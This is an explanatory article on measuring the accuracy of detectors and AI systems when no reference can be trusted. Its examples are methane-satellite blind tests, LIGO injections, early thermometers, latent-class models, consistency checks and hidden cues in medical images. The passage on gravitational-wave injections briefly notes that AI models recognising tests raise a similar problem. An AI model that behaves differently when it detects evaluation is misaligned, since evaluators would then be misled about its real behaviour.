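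The six teams in the 2022 test raised no false alarms on 34 blanks. How high could their true false-alarm rate have been? If the rate is *f* and the blanks are independent, the chance of passing all 34 is (1 − *f*)³⁴. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/34) = 0.084

A clean record on 34 blanks is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 8.8%, estimated by dividing 3 by the number of blanks.

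A false-alarm rate of 8.4% would make a detector almost useless for searching the globe. Suppose one scene in a thousand holds a plume and the system detects 53% of plumes, as the teams did in 2022. In a million scenes, it would find 530 of the 1,000 plumes, but it would also raise about 84,000 false alarms in the 999,000 empty scenes. Only 0.6% of its alarms would be true. Even if it detected every plume, that share would rise to just over 1%.

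For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 5,700 independent blanks with no false alarms, far more than any release campaign has provided.

Even 8.4% is too optimistic, because the 34 answers were not independent. Several teams often analysed the same image. The Chinese satellite Huanjing 2B, for example, took its only picture while no gas was flowing, and every team that analysed it was counted as passing a blank. Another "blank" was a real release of 5 kilograms an hour, which Sherwin and colleagues treated as zero because Sentinel-2 could not plausibly have detected it. If the 34 answers contained only as much information as 12 independent ones, the upper limit would be 22%. The limit also applies to the six teams as a group, and a single team with no false alarms on five blanks could still have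 a false-alarm rate of 45%.

Later tests showed that this caution was justified. In 2025, the teams raised 71 false alarms on 619 blanks, or 11%. Orbio Earth, which had made no mistakes on Sentinel-2 in 2022, raised most of its false alarms on images from that satellite. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial systems at a site in France belonging to the oil company TotalEnergies. The systems included drones, continuous monitors and a satellite service, and their false-detection rates ranged from 0 to 11%.

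### From the test site to the oil field

In Arizona, most teams knew where to look, an advantage they lack in ordinary work. GHGSat's software outlined plumes by starting from the known source and spreading outwards. NASA's analysts examined the map near the release site. The Dutch space research organisation SRON noted that in some cases it could see a faint signal at the source that it would not have reported with confidence anywhere else.

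To show how much this helped, Stanford made the teams in the 2022 test submit a methane map of the surrounding four square kilometres with every estimate. On some of these maps, a pond and a highway looked as strong as the real plume. An analyst could often rule them out by comparing the map with an ordinary photograph, or with a map from a day without a release. But someone searching an unfamiliar region may have no image known to be free of gas.

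The site was also unusually easy to survey because it was bright, uniform desert with little equipment on it, whereas a working gas plant has pipes, tanks and buildings that can cause errors in the methane map. Performance in the field may be worse even in similar terrain. Carbon Mapper, the non-profit that analyses images from the Tanager-1 satellite, found all 31 releases it assessed in Arizona. The researchers then examined 762 plumes that Tanager-1 had detected in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing desert region. Small leaks should be more common than large ones there, but as leak size decreased, the number of detections levelled off between 200 and 400 kilograms an hour and then fell. The satellite probably misses many leaks of that size in normal use.

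Participation was voluntary, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole performs. The analysis company Satelytics and the operator of the Spanish GEISAT satellite declined to take part. MethaneSAT's team submitted nothing for the 12 releases made for it before the satellite failed in June 2025, and the researchers never learned why. Teams that did take part could withhold any answer for any reason. Geolabe, which ranks first in the Sentinel-2 table, submitted results in only one quarter and gave answers for 26 of 46 images. It set aside ten because of cloud and nine for other reasons. The supplement therefore also includes a chart that counts every unanswered release as a miss, which lowers detection rates throughout. A company choosing a monitoring service needs those figures too, because they include leaks that the service would miss under cloud.

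Revealing the truth every quarter let teams improve their methods, but it also taught them what to expect in later quarters. By the end of the year, a team could have studied dozens of images of the same patch of desert alongside the answers. Between the second and fourth quarters, UNEP's team changed the wind formula it used for EMIT. Some developers also reuse the results of past tests. Orbio Earth, for instance, checks its model against plumes from Stanford's earlier blind releases. This is a sensible use of the data, but a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it does well on those plumes can no longer use them as a blind test. Future tests will need new sites as well as new releases.

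### Fake signals in gravitational-wave data

The methane teams always knew they were being tested, and they may have looked harder than usual. (AI models that recognise tests raise a similar problem.) Physicists who search for gravitational waves avoided this problem. The waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions, and the LIGO detectors in the United States and Virgo in Italy detect them by measuring minute movements of mirrors. The physicists let a few colleagues secretly move the mirrors to imitate a passing wave. Everyone else knew that such a blind injection might happen, but not when.

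In September 2010, the detectors recorded what looked like two massive objects spiralling into each other. The physicists nicknamed the signal the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. They spent about six months checking it and drafted a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that their colleagues had injected the signal. The analysts had noticed an earlier injection, in 2007, but decided it was too weak to announce as a detection.

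This tested the software, and it tested whether several hundred people, under normal working conditions, would notice a signal, rule out other explanations and agree on how confident to be. It also took them months of work and made real discoveries harder to trust. When LIGO recorded its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, the physicists had to start by making sure that nobody had injected it.

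Two injections could not show how often noise alone would fool the analysts, so the physicists measured that separately. A real wave reaches the two LIGO sites within about 10 milliseconds of each other. When the physicists shifted one site's recording by several seconds, any signals that still matched had to be coincidences. Repeating this with many shifts turned a few months of data into the equivalent of thousands of years of blank data. From this, they estimated that noise would imitate the Big Dog less than once in 7,000 years.

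Methane researchers have no equally good way to make blanks, because they cannot remove a real leak by shifting one satellite image against another. They could copy the injections, though. A tester could add simulated plumes to a few ordinary images before they reached UNEP's analysts, at places where nobody expected a test. This would measure how well the software and the analysts work together, provided that the simulated plumes looked like real ones. An unannounced release of real gas at a working oil field would remove the need for simulation, but the tester would need the operator's cooperation and would have to stop UNEP from warning the government about the release.

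## Estimating accuracy when no reference can be trusted

Engineers can test a methane detector by releasing a known amount of gas, but doctors cannot infect patients with tuberculosis to test a diagnostic tool. For many claims, every available reference is sometimes wrong, and nobody knows how often. Evaluators can still learn something from where several imperfect sources agree and disagree, as long as the sources do not all have the same errors.

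### The first thermometers

The philosopher Hasok Chang described an early case of this problem in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. A thermometer shows the length of a column of liquid, and its maker must assume a rule for converting length into temperature. Testing that rule requires knowing the true temperature, which requires a thermometer that someone already trusts. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, shows how much the choice of liquid mattered. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, then when the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol thermometer reads 44°C and the water thermometer reads 26°C.

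In 1772 the Genevan scholar Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers filled with different liquids against a temperature he thought he could calculate. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to end up exactly halfway between the two. The mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6 on an 80-degree scale where he had calculated 40. But his calculation relied on the untested assumption that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which John Dalton, among others, disputed.

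The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, argued for a weaker requirement, that thermometers of one type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer, which measures the pressure of trapped air, read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air.

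His test can eliminate bad instruments, but it cannot show that the remaining ones are accurate. Thermometers whose needles are all stuck at 20°C agree perfectly. If two types had each passed the test but given different readings, the test could not have shown which to trust.

According to Chang, scientists made progress anyway by correcting standards against each other in rounds, which he calls epistemic iteration. The sense of touch gave people a reason to trust the first crude instruments, which then revealed errors in the sense of touch. Barwich and Chang (2015) describe the later rounds in *Sensory Measurements*. Physicists learned from data collected with mercury thermometers that gases were more reliable, then corrected mercury thermometers against gas ones. Lord Kelvin's theory of absolute temperature later showed that gas thermometers were also only approximately right.

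Barwich and Chang also describe standards that support one another. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Other methods measured how long a hot object took to cool, how much ice it melted or how much it warmed water. These agreed reasonably well with each other but not with Wedgwood's, and scientists abandoned his. This reasoning is sound if the methods err for different reasons. Melting ice and warming water both measure the heat an object gives off, so an object whose capacity for heat changes with temperature could make both wrong in the same way.

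The same approach helps with tests of people's sense of smell. A patient may fail an odour-naming test because they cannot smell or because they cannot find the word. Doctors can compare the result with that of a test that needs no words, which measures how the patient's sniffing changes when a bad smell arrives.

Philosophers disagree about what such agreement proves. Isaac (2018) argues in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that successful measurement gives limited but true knowledge of stable features of the world. Others conclude only that the standards are consistent with one another.

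### Scoring an AI against a less accurate reader

Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions about X-rays and is right 85% of the time. An AI is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the doctor's, meaning that it is no more likely to be wrong when the doctor is wrong. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

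An evaluator who takes the doctor's answers as the truth will therefore report that the AI is 81.5% accurate. A perfect AI would score 85%. An AI that copied all the doctor's errors would score 100% despite being right only 85% of the time. Noisy ratings distort correlations in the same way.

If the evaluator knows the doctor's accuracy *r*, the calculation can run backwards:

AI's accuracy = (agreement − (1 − *r*)) / (2*r* − 1)

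For the independent AI this gives (0.815 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.95, which is correct. For the copying AI it gives 121%, an impossible result that makes the error obvious. The error is harder to notice when the copying is milder. If an AI is wrong on 10 of 100 X-rays, including 4 of the 15 that the doctor gets wrong, the two agree on 83, and the formula gives the AI's accuracy as 97% when it is really 90%.

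The evaluator can learn which of the two is more accurate, without assuming independence, by sending only their disagreements for a more reliable test. In the original example, the doctor and the AI disagree on 18.5% of X-rays, made up of 14.25% where the AI is right and 4.25% where the doctor is right. The AI is therefore exactly 10 percentage points more accurate. This method doesn't detect the errors they share, as with adjudicated heart scans.

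### Two tests in two populations

Usually nobody knows the doctor's accuracy either. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests at once by giving both to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease. They used a latent-class model, a statistical model that estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests without knowing the true answers.

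The six unknowns are each test's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of people who are ill in each population. Each population's results fall into four groups (both tests positive, only the first, only the second, neither). The four counts must add up to the number of people tested, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and two populations supply six. A single population would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

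*Se* and *Sp* stand for sensitivity and specificity, and *p* for the share who are ill. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation for the first group:

share positive on both = *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ × *p* + (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂) × (1 − *p*)

The first part counts ill people whom both tests detect, and the second counts healthy people whom both wrongly flag as ill. The other groups have similar equations.

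The method assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test is equally accurate in both, and that the tests' errors are independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that independence means that, once an animal's true state is known, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other.

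Suppose a doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and an AI has 90% and 95%. They examine 2,000 people at a clinic, half of them ill, and 2,000 people in the surrounding community, a tenth of them ill. The table gives the expected counts if their errors are independent, and if the AI shares many of the doctor's errors:

| | Independent errors, clinic | Independent errors, community | Shared errors, clinic | Shared errors, community |
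|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say ill | 725 | 153 | 820 | 228 |
| Only the doctor says ill | 175 | 187 | 80 | 112 |
| Only the AI says ill | 225 | 117 | 130 | 42 |
| Neither says ill | 875 | 1,543 | 970 | 1,618 |

With independent errors, the doctor calls 45% of the clinic's patients ill and 17% of the community, a gap of 28 percentage points. The AI's gap is 34 points. Each gap equals the difference in how common the disease is, multiplied by (*Se* + *Sp* − 1). That quantity must therefore be 34/28, or 1.21, times as large for the AI as for the doctor. The number of people whom both call ill supplies the rest of the information, and solving the equations returns all six true values. (A mirror-image solution, with "ill" and "healthy" swapped, fits equally well, so the analyst must also assume that the tests are better than guessing.)

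In the last two columns the doctor and the AI are exactly as accurate as before, but their errors overlap. Among every 1,000 ill people the AI misses 100, and the doctor misses 80 of the same people instead of 20. Among every 1,000 healthy people the AI raises 50 false alarms, and the doctor raises 40 of the same ones instead of 5. An analyst who still assumes independence gets these results:

| | True value | Estimate |
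|---|---|---|
| Doctor's sensitivity | 80% | 87% |
| Doctor's specificity | 90% | 94% |
| AI's sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| AI's specificity | 95% | 99.6% |
| Share ill at the clinic | 50% | 48% |
| Share ill in the community | 10% | 13% |

The wrong estimates reproduce every count exactly. With six unknowns and six numbers, there is no information left over to expose the mistake.

The other assumptions can fail too. People at a clinic are often sicker than people found by screening, so their disease may be easier to detect. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* describes a plan to use slaughtered and live animals as the two populations. But the infection was about equally common in both, so the researchers merged them and relied partly on earlier knowledge of one test's accuracy.

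Analysts can add terms for shared errors to the equations. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this for two antibody tests because both measure the same biological process. But each added term is another unknown, and estimating it requires more tests or outside information.

### Many raters

A year before Hui and Walter, Dawid and Skene published a method for larger groups of raters. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from the answers on record. Their algorithm works as follows:

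1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. For each rater, calculate how often they give each answer to each kind of item. The resulting table is the rater's confusion matrix. Also calculate how common each label is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for each item. For label *k*, multiply the share of items with that label by every rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if *k* is true. Then scale the results so that an item's probabilities add up to 1.
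4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose half of a set of images contain a plume. A rater who is right 95% of the time marks a plume in one image, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time do not. The weight for "plume" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the weight for "no plume" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, so the probability of a plume is 0.152 / 0.170, or 89%.

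For yes-or-no labels from a single population, the method needs at least three raters. With three, there are seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of positive items), and the eight possible combinations of answers supply seven independent frequencies. Four raters supply 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six to check the model's fit. Even with enough raters, the algorithm can reach a poor solution if it starts from bad guesses.

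*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm to combine labels from only two language models. Two raters are too few, however many categories there are, so the result must have depended heavily on the 400 human-labelled examples the researchers started from and on their assumption that the models were usually right.

The method can work well in cases where researchers can check its results. *BayesPath* (2026) applied a version to an AI that identifies organs from microscope slides, using several views of each slide. Without the true labels, the algorithm recovered the AI's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle. The researchers gave all the views of a slide the combined weight of one vote, a sensible precaution because an AI that misreads one view may well misread the next.

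Shared errors can make the algorithm score the least accurate raters as perfect. Suppose three AI systems make identical errors and are right 80% of the time, while two people are each right 90% of the time. The people's errors are independent of each other and of the AIs' errors. The three AIs always form the majority, so step 2 gives each AI an accuracy of 100% and each person an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Step 3 doesn't change these estimates, and the algorithm stops.

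An AI trained on people's labels is likely to share their consistent errors, just as an odour monitor calibrated against a panel is. If people regularly label a certain kind of scar as disease, the network learns to do the same. People and networks may also work from the same flawed image, as with the methane maps that UNEP's analysts use. Finally, some items are hard for everyone. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the Dawid-Skene model does not account for differences in difficulty.

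### A tuberculosis survey in South Africa

*Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* (Keter, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. It analyses data from 4,976 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal who had given sputum samples because of symptoms or a suspicious chest X-ray. Each person had six results: reported symptoms, a radiologist's reading, scores from two versions of an AI called CAD4TB, a genetic test of the sputum, and a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria. The radiologist had not seen the AI's scores.

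The team fitted several latent-class models to the same data:

| | All errors independent | Some shared errors among people with tuberculosis | Shared errors among people without it as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with tuberculosis | 18.6% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Sensitivity of culture | 11.5% | 5.6% | 76.1% |
| Sensitivity of the newer AI | 88.2% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Specificity of the newer AI | 98.4% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
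| Specificity of the radiologist | 79.3% | 80.1% | 66.8% |

The first model makes the AI look excellent and culture look useless because it treats related results as independent. Pneumonia, other lung diseases and old tuberculosis can cause symptoms and also mark an X-ray, so symptoms, the radiologist and the AI can all raise the same false alarm. The two versions of the AI are even more closely related. The model treats agreement among these results as strong evidence of tuberculosis, so in effect it found the people with abnormal lungs. The newer AI flagged 18.0% of the X-rays, close to the model's estimate of 18.6%, while only 75 people (1.5%) had a positive sputum test.

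The data alone gave little basis for choosing between the models. From the second model to the third, the estimated share of people with tuberculosis fell from 20.5% to 1.1%, but the deviance, a measure of misfit, fell only from 5,025.0 to 5,017.3. Another measure improved more clearly. Keter and colleagues also knew enough about tuberculosis to recognise 18.6% as unrealistic and to expect X-ray readings to share errors. An evaluator of a new kind of sensor may have no such knowledge.

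Standard checks of a model's fit do not reliably show which tests share errors. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, in which the first two shared errors among ill people. They then fitted models that assumed the tests' errors were independent. A common check, which compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the model's prediction, detected a problem in 74% of cases. It flagged the right pair in only 12%, and wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests in 65%. Analysts therefore need to use knowledge of how the tests work to judge which ones are likely to fail together.

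Outside assumptions matter even more when many people never take the best test. Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, analysed 61,848 X-rays from a Kenyan survey in which only about 15% of people had given sputum. They used a model to estimate that CAD4TB could detect 95% of cases with a specificity of 83%, while clinical officers with a week's training in reading X-rays detected 44% with a specificity of 89%. But the 95% interval for the officers' sensitivity was 24% to 66%, and the team had fixed the specificity of the sputum tests at 99% in advance. The comparison favours the AI, but it depends on the model's estimates for people who had no sputum test.

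### Consistency checks

Evaluators can catch some errors without estimating anyone's accuracy by asking related questions whose answers must be consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents this as a general method. The evaluator chooses inputs that are related in a known way, works out how the correct answers must be related, and looks for cases where the model's answers violate that relation. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't identify which.

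They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win. Yet across 200,000 such positions, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A beginner can recognise these as errors without knowing the right evaluation. Letting the program search eight times as much made them only three to seven times rarer. A search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many of the largest errors as random sampling did.

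Fluri and colleagues also tested language models that were current in 2023. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but for 10.9% of questions the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points. The team also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. It refused bail to 78 suspects whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse.

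Similar checks would suit many systems that judge smells and gases. The predicted smell of a mixture should not change when someone reorders the list of ingredients. If an evaluator adds simulated methane to a satellite image, the estimated amount of gas should not fall. These tests take few resources and need no panel or flow meter.

A developer can remove one kind of contradiction without making the model more reliable overall. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large contradictions between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka, Tramèr and others later found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but the researchers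 needed questions with known outcomes to show this.

Passing a consistency check does not show that a model is correct. A forecaster that answers "50%" to every question gives consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite, and rewording the question never changes its answer. An AI that always overestimates methane by 50% would pass the test with simulated gas, since its estimate would still rise whenever the evaluator added more.

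## Cues no person can see, and how false ones are exposed

When a network infers a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the patient's record can confirm the answer, but nobody can see the cue the network used. So a high score may come from a real feature of the body or from a shortcut, such as a difference between cameras.

### Age and sex from the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), the preprint of a 2018 journal article, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The reference answers came from recorded age and sex, blood-pressure readings and later records of serious heart events, rather than from the photographs. For yes-or-no predictions, the researchers reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen positive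 case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. The table gives results for 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

| Prediction | Network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 for guessing |
| Age | 3.3 years off on average | 7.1 years off if the guess is always the average age |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.4 mmHg off | 14.6 mmHg off if the guess is always the average |
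| Current smoker | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 for guessing |
| Serious heart event within five years | AUC 0.70 | 0.72 for SCORE, a standard risk calculator |

UK Biobank photographed everyone with the same camera model, so differences between camera models cannot explain the result for sex. The network did equally well on 999 patients of an American screening service that used several makes of camera.

The result for heart events is less impressive than it looks. Age alone predicted them with an AUC of 0.66, and adding the network's prediction to the SCORE calculator left its AUC at 0.72. The network may mostly have estimated age and blood pressure from the picture, which would help a clinic that lacks those figures but would reveal nothing new about the heart. There were also only 105 events, too few to show a small improvement. *Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular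 disease risk* (2022) reports that a retinal system was up to 12% more accurate than a score based on another standard calculator. But the system also received each patient's age, sex and ethnicity, and its own developers made the comparison.

To find out what the networks used, Poplin's team produced heat maps of the areas that influenced each prediction. Three eye specialists looked at 100 maps per prediction without knowing which prediction each map was for. They agreed that blood vessels stood out in 98% of the maps for systolic blood pressure, which makes medical sense. For sex, the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, stood out in 78% and the vessels in 71%. The maps are weak evidence about the mechanism because they came from smaller, less accurate networks that the team trained separately, and because a highlighted optic disc doesn't show whether the network uses its size,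 its colour or something else.

### Self-reported race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99, and 0.91 to 0.98 when they tested a network on another institution's images. Radiologists generally think the task is impossible. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a chest X-ray model encoded significantly more demographic information, such as race, than radiologists did.

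Gichoya's team tried to find the cue by predicting race from suspected explanations without the image, and by removing information from the image.

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays of patients with no disease finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas clipped, to hide bone density | 0.95–0.96 |
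| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays, after training on data with equal disease distribution | 0.75 |

They also filtered out the large shapes until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks trained on these pictures still performed well. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that networks given only one ninth of the image had AUCs ranging from 0.60 for the bottom middle to 0.88 for the top middle.

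The paper concludes that none of the suspected factors explains the result. The last row of the table supports this less well than the others. The drop to 0.75 may come from a smaller training set, but it could also mean that disease contributes more than the predictions from diagnoses suggest, since an X-ray contains more information about a disease than a diagnosis does.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traced part of the models' ability to recognize race to the way staff take the picture. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, name the view, or the beam's direction through the patient, as a major contributor. The beam usually passes from back to front through a standing patient and from front to back through one in bed. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that success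 at other hospitals made local differences in imaging practice an unlikely explanation, but if many hospitals X-ray a larger share of one group in bed, the cue will work at a new hospital too.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether the cue lies in shades of grey rather than anatomy. They counted how many pixels had each brightness, which discards every shape in the picture. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the counts alone were enough to identify race. Exposure settings or body composition could produce differences in these counts.

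A network that can identify race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Banerjee's team took a network trained to find disease, froze it and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so information about race was available in the network. The team warns in its preprint that if a model used race to misdiagnose all Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the images. A hospital could still find out by using its records to compare the model's error rates across races.

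Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test on a network trained only on frontal X-rays, with one image per patient, and race was much harder to recover. They then cropped the images to a box around the lungs, or masked everything outside the lungs:

| | Race, training hospital | Race, outside data | Diagnosis, outside data | Average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
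| Full image | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything but the lungs masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

They conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning, but the table supports only the narrower claim that cropping makes race harder to recover on outside data. Masking hid race best but left the gap in diagnostic performance unchanged, so much of the gap probably has other causes. Earlier work they cite supports this. Disease-detecting networks held about as much information on race as a network trained on everyday photographs, and differences in missed diagnoses tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and disease.

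### Weak hearts from an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors need a scan, usually ultrasound, to measure the ejection fraction. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ECGs and ultrasound results from 44,959 patients at the Mayo Clinic. In another 52,870 patients, it detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

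Some of the network's false alarms may have been early warnings. Among patients whose ultrasound showed no heart weakness, those it flagged later developed it at about four times the rate of the others. The network may have detected electrical changes that come before the muscle weakens. But ultrasound measurements of ejection fraction vary from reader to reader, so some of these patients may already have had a weak heart that the scan missed. The network may also respond to age or other conditions that lead to heart failure.

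*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of such systems outside the laboratory. In a test at four American health systems, one product had a sensitivity of 84.5% on 13,960 recordings. Another 2,040 recordings did not meet its technical requirements, and sensitivity fell to 76.5% in an analysis that accounted for them. Only 30.5% of the product's alarms were true. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* puts this share at 39.9% for a European test of Attia's model.

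Another group wanted to test 51 published models independently but could obtain only four. They used MRI as the reference, which matters because a network trained on ultrasound readings may copy the readers' habits. On 1,203 patients, the four models had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.93. All did worse on patients with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat.

Two randomised trials tested whether the predictions change what doctors find. In the first, of 22,641 American primary care patients, the odds of a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction were 1.32 times as high when doctors received the AI's result. In the second, of 13,631 inpatients outside the heart wards of a Taiwanese hospital, doctors made the diagnosis at 1.5 times the usual rate. The total number of ultrasound scans did not rise in either trial, so doctors seem to have become better at choosing which patients to scan. In both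 trials, about half the flagged patients had no follow-up examination. Neither trial was designed to show whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

### Gases recognised before their release

Metal-oxide gas sensors change their electrical resistance when a gas reacts with their surface. They are cheap, but their readings for the same gas drift over months as the surface ages or picks up contaminants.

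In 2013, Vergara and colleagues published 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. At least 17 publications used the recordings to test programs that recognise gases. In each recording, the gas flowed from the 20th second to the 200th. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) used the recording times in the file names to show that Vergara's team had measured the gases in batches, often weeks apart. The gas could therefore be identified from the sensors' resting level, which indicated the date of the recording.

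They trained a simple classifier on a tenth of a second of data at a time:

| | Accuracy before the release | Accuracy after the gas reached the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gases, raw readings | 94% | 100% |
| Ten gases, starting level subtracted | 10% at first, then well above it | nearly 100% |
| Three gases, raw readings | about 75% | barely higher |
| Three gases, starting level subtracted | slightly above 33% | slightly above 60% |

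Subtracting the starting level is the standard correction for drift. It failed on the full dataset because the sensors also drifted within each recording, in a way that varied with the date. Vergara's team had recorded the three gases in the lower rows close together in time. Dennler and colleagues also dropped the worst sensor and chose a place in the tunnel where drift was weaker. The last row is the only one where accuracy starts near chance and rises when the gas arrives, as it should. The sensors at the chosen place probably received less gas, so the 60% is not an estimate of what the other programs would really have achieved.

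The usual random split into training and test data hid the problem because it put recordings from the same batch on both sides, as it does with neighbouring pixels. The dataset's description also mentioned "a random order", which readers could take to apply to the order of the gases. Researchers could find the fault only because Vergara's team had shared the raw data with the time of every recording.

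### SmellNet

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem in *SMELLNET*, a newer dataset. They recorded 50 foods, such as nuts, spices and fruit, with a portable device that measured gases, temperature, humidity and air pressure. Each food had six ten-minute sessions on different days, and the team cleared the air after each one. They trained on five sessions per food and tested on held-out data, so a network could not succeed just by recognising a session from training.

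The best network named the right food 65.3% of the time, against 2% for guessing. On data collected a week after training, its accuracy collapsed:

| | Nuts | Spices |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 95.6% | 56.7% |
| A week later | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| A week later, trained on changes in the readings | 5.9% | 25.4% |
| Five people smelling the foods blind | 6.7% | 25.0% |

For the third row, the team replaced each reading with its change from 25 steps earlier. This removes slow drift, and it helped with spices but not with nuts. The paper says that its models can outperform people, but with only five participants, the differences in the table are weak evidence for this. The task was also hard for people, who had to choose among 50 names for a smell.

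The collapse shows that the network depended on something that did not last a week. This could be the room's conditions on the recording days, or a real response to the food that the sensors later registered at a different level. Feng and colleagues could distinguish these by scoring a network on temperature, humidity and pressure alone. If those three readings identify cashews, the foods can be told apart by when they were recorded. This is worth checking because the main text doesn't mention randomizing the order of foods. Sessions with no food would also help.

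### Smell questions for language models

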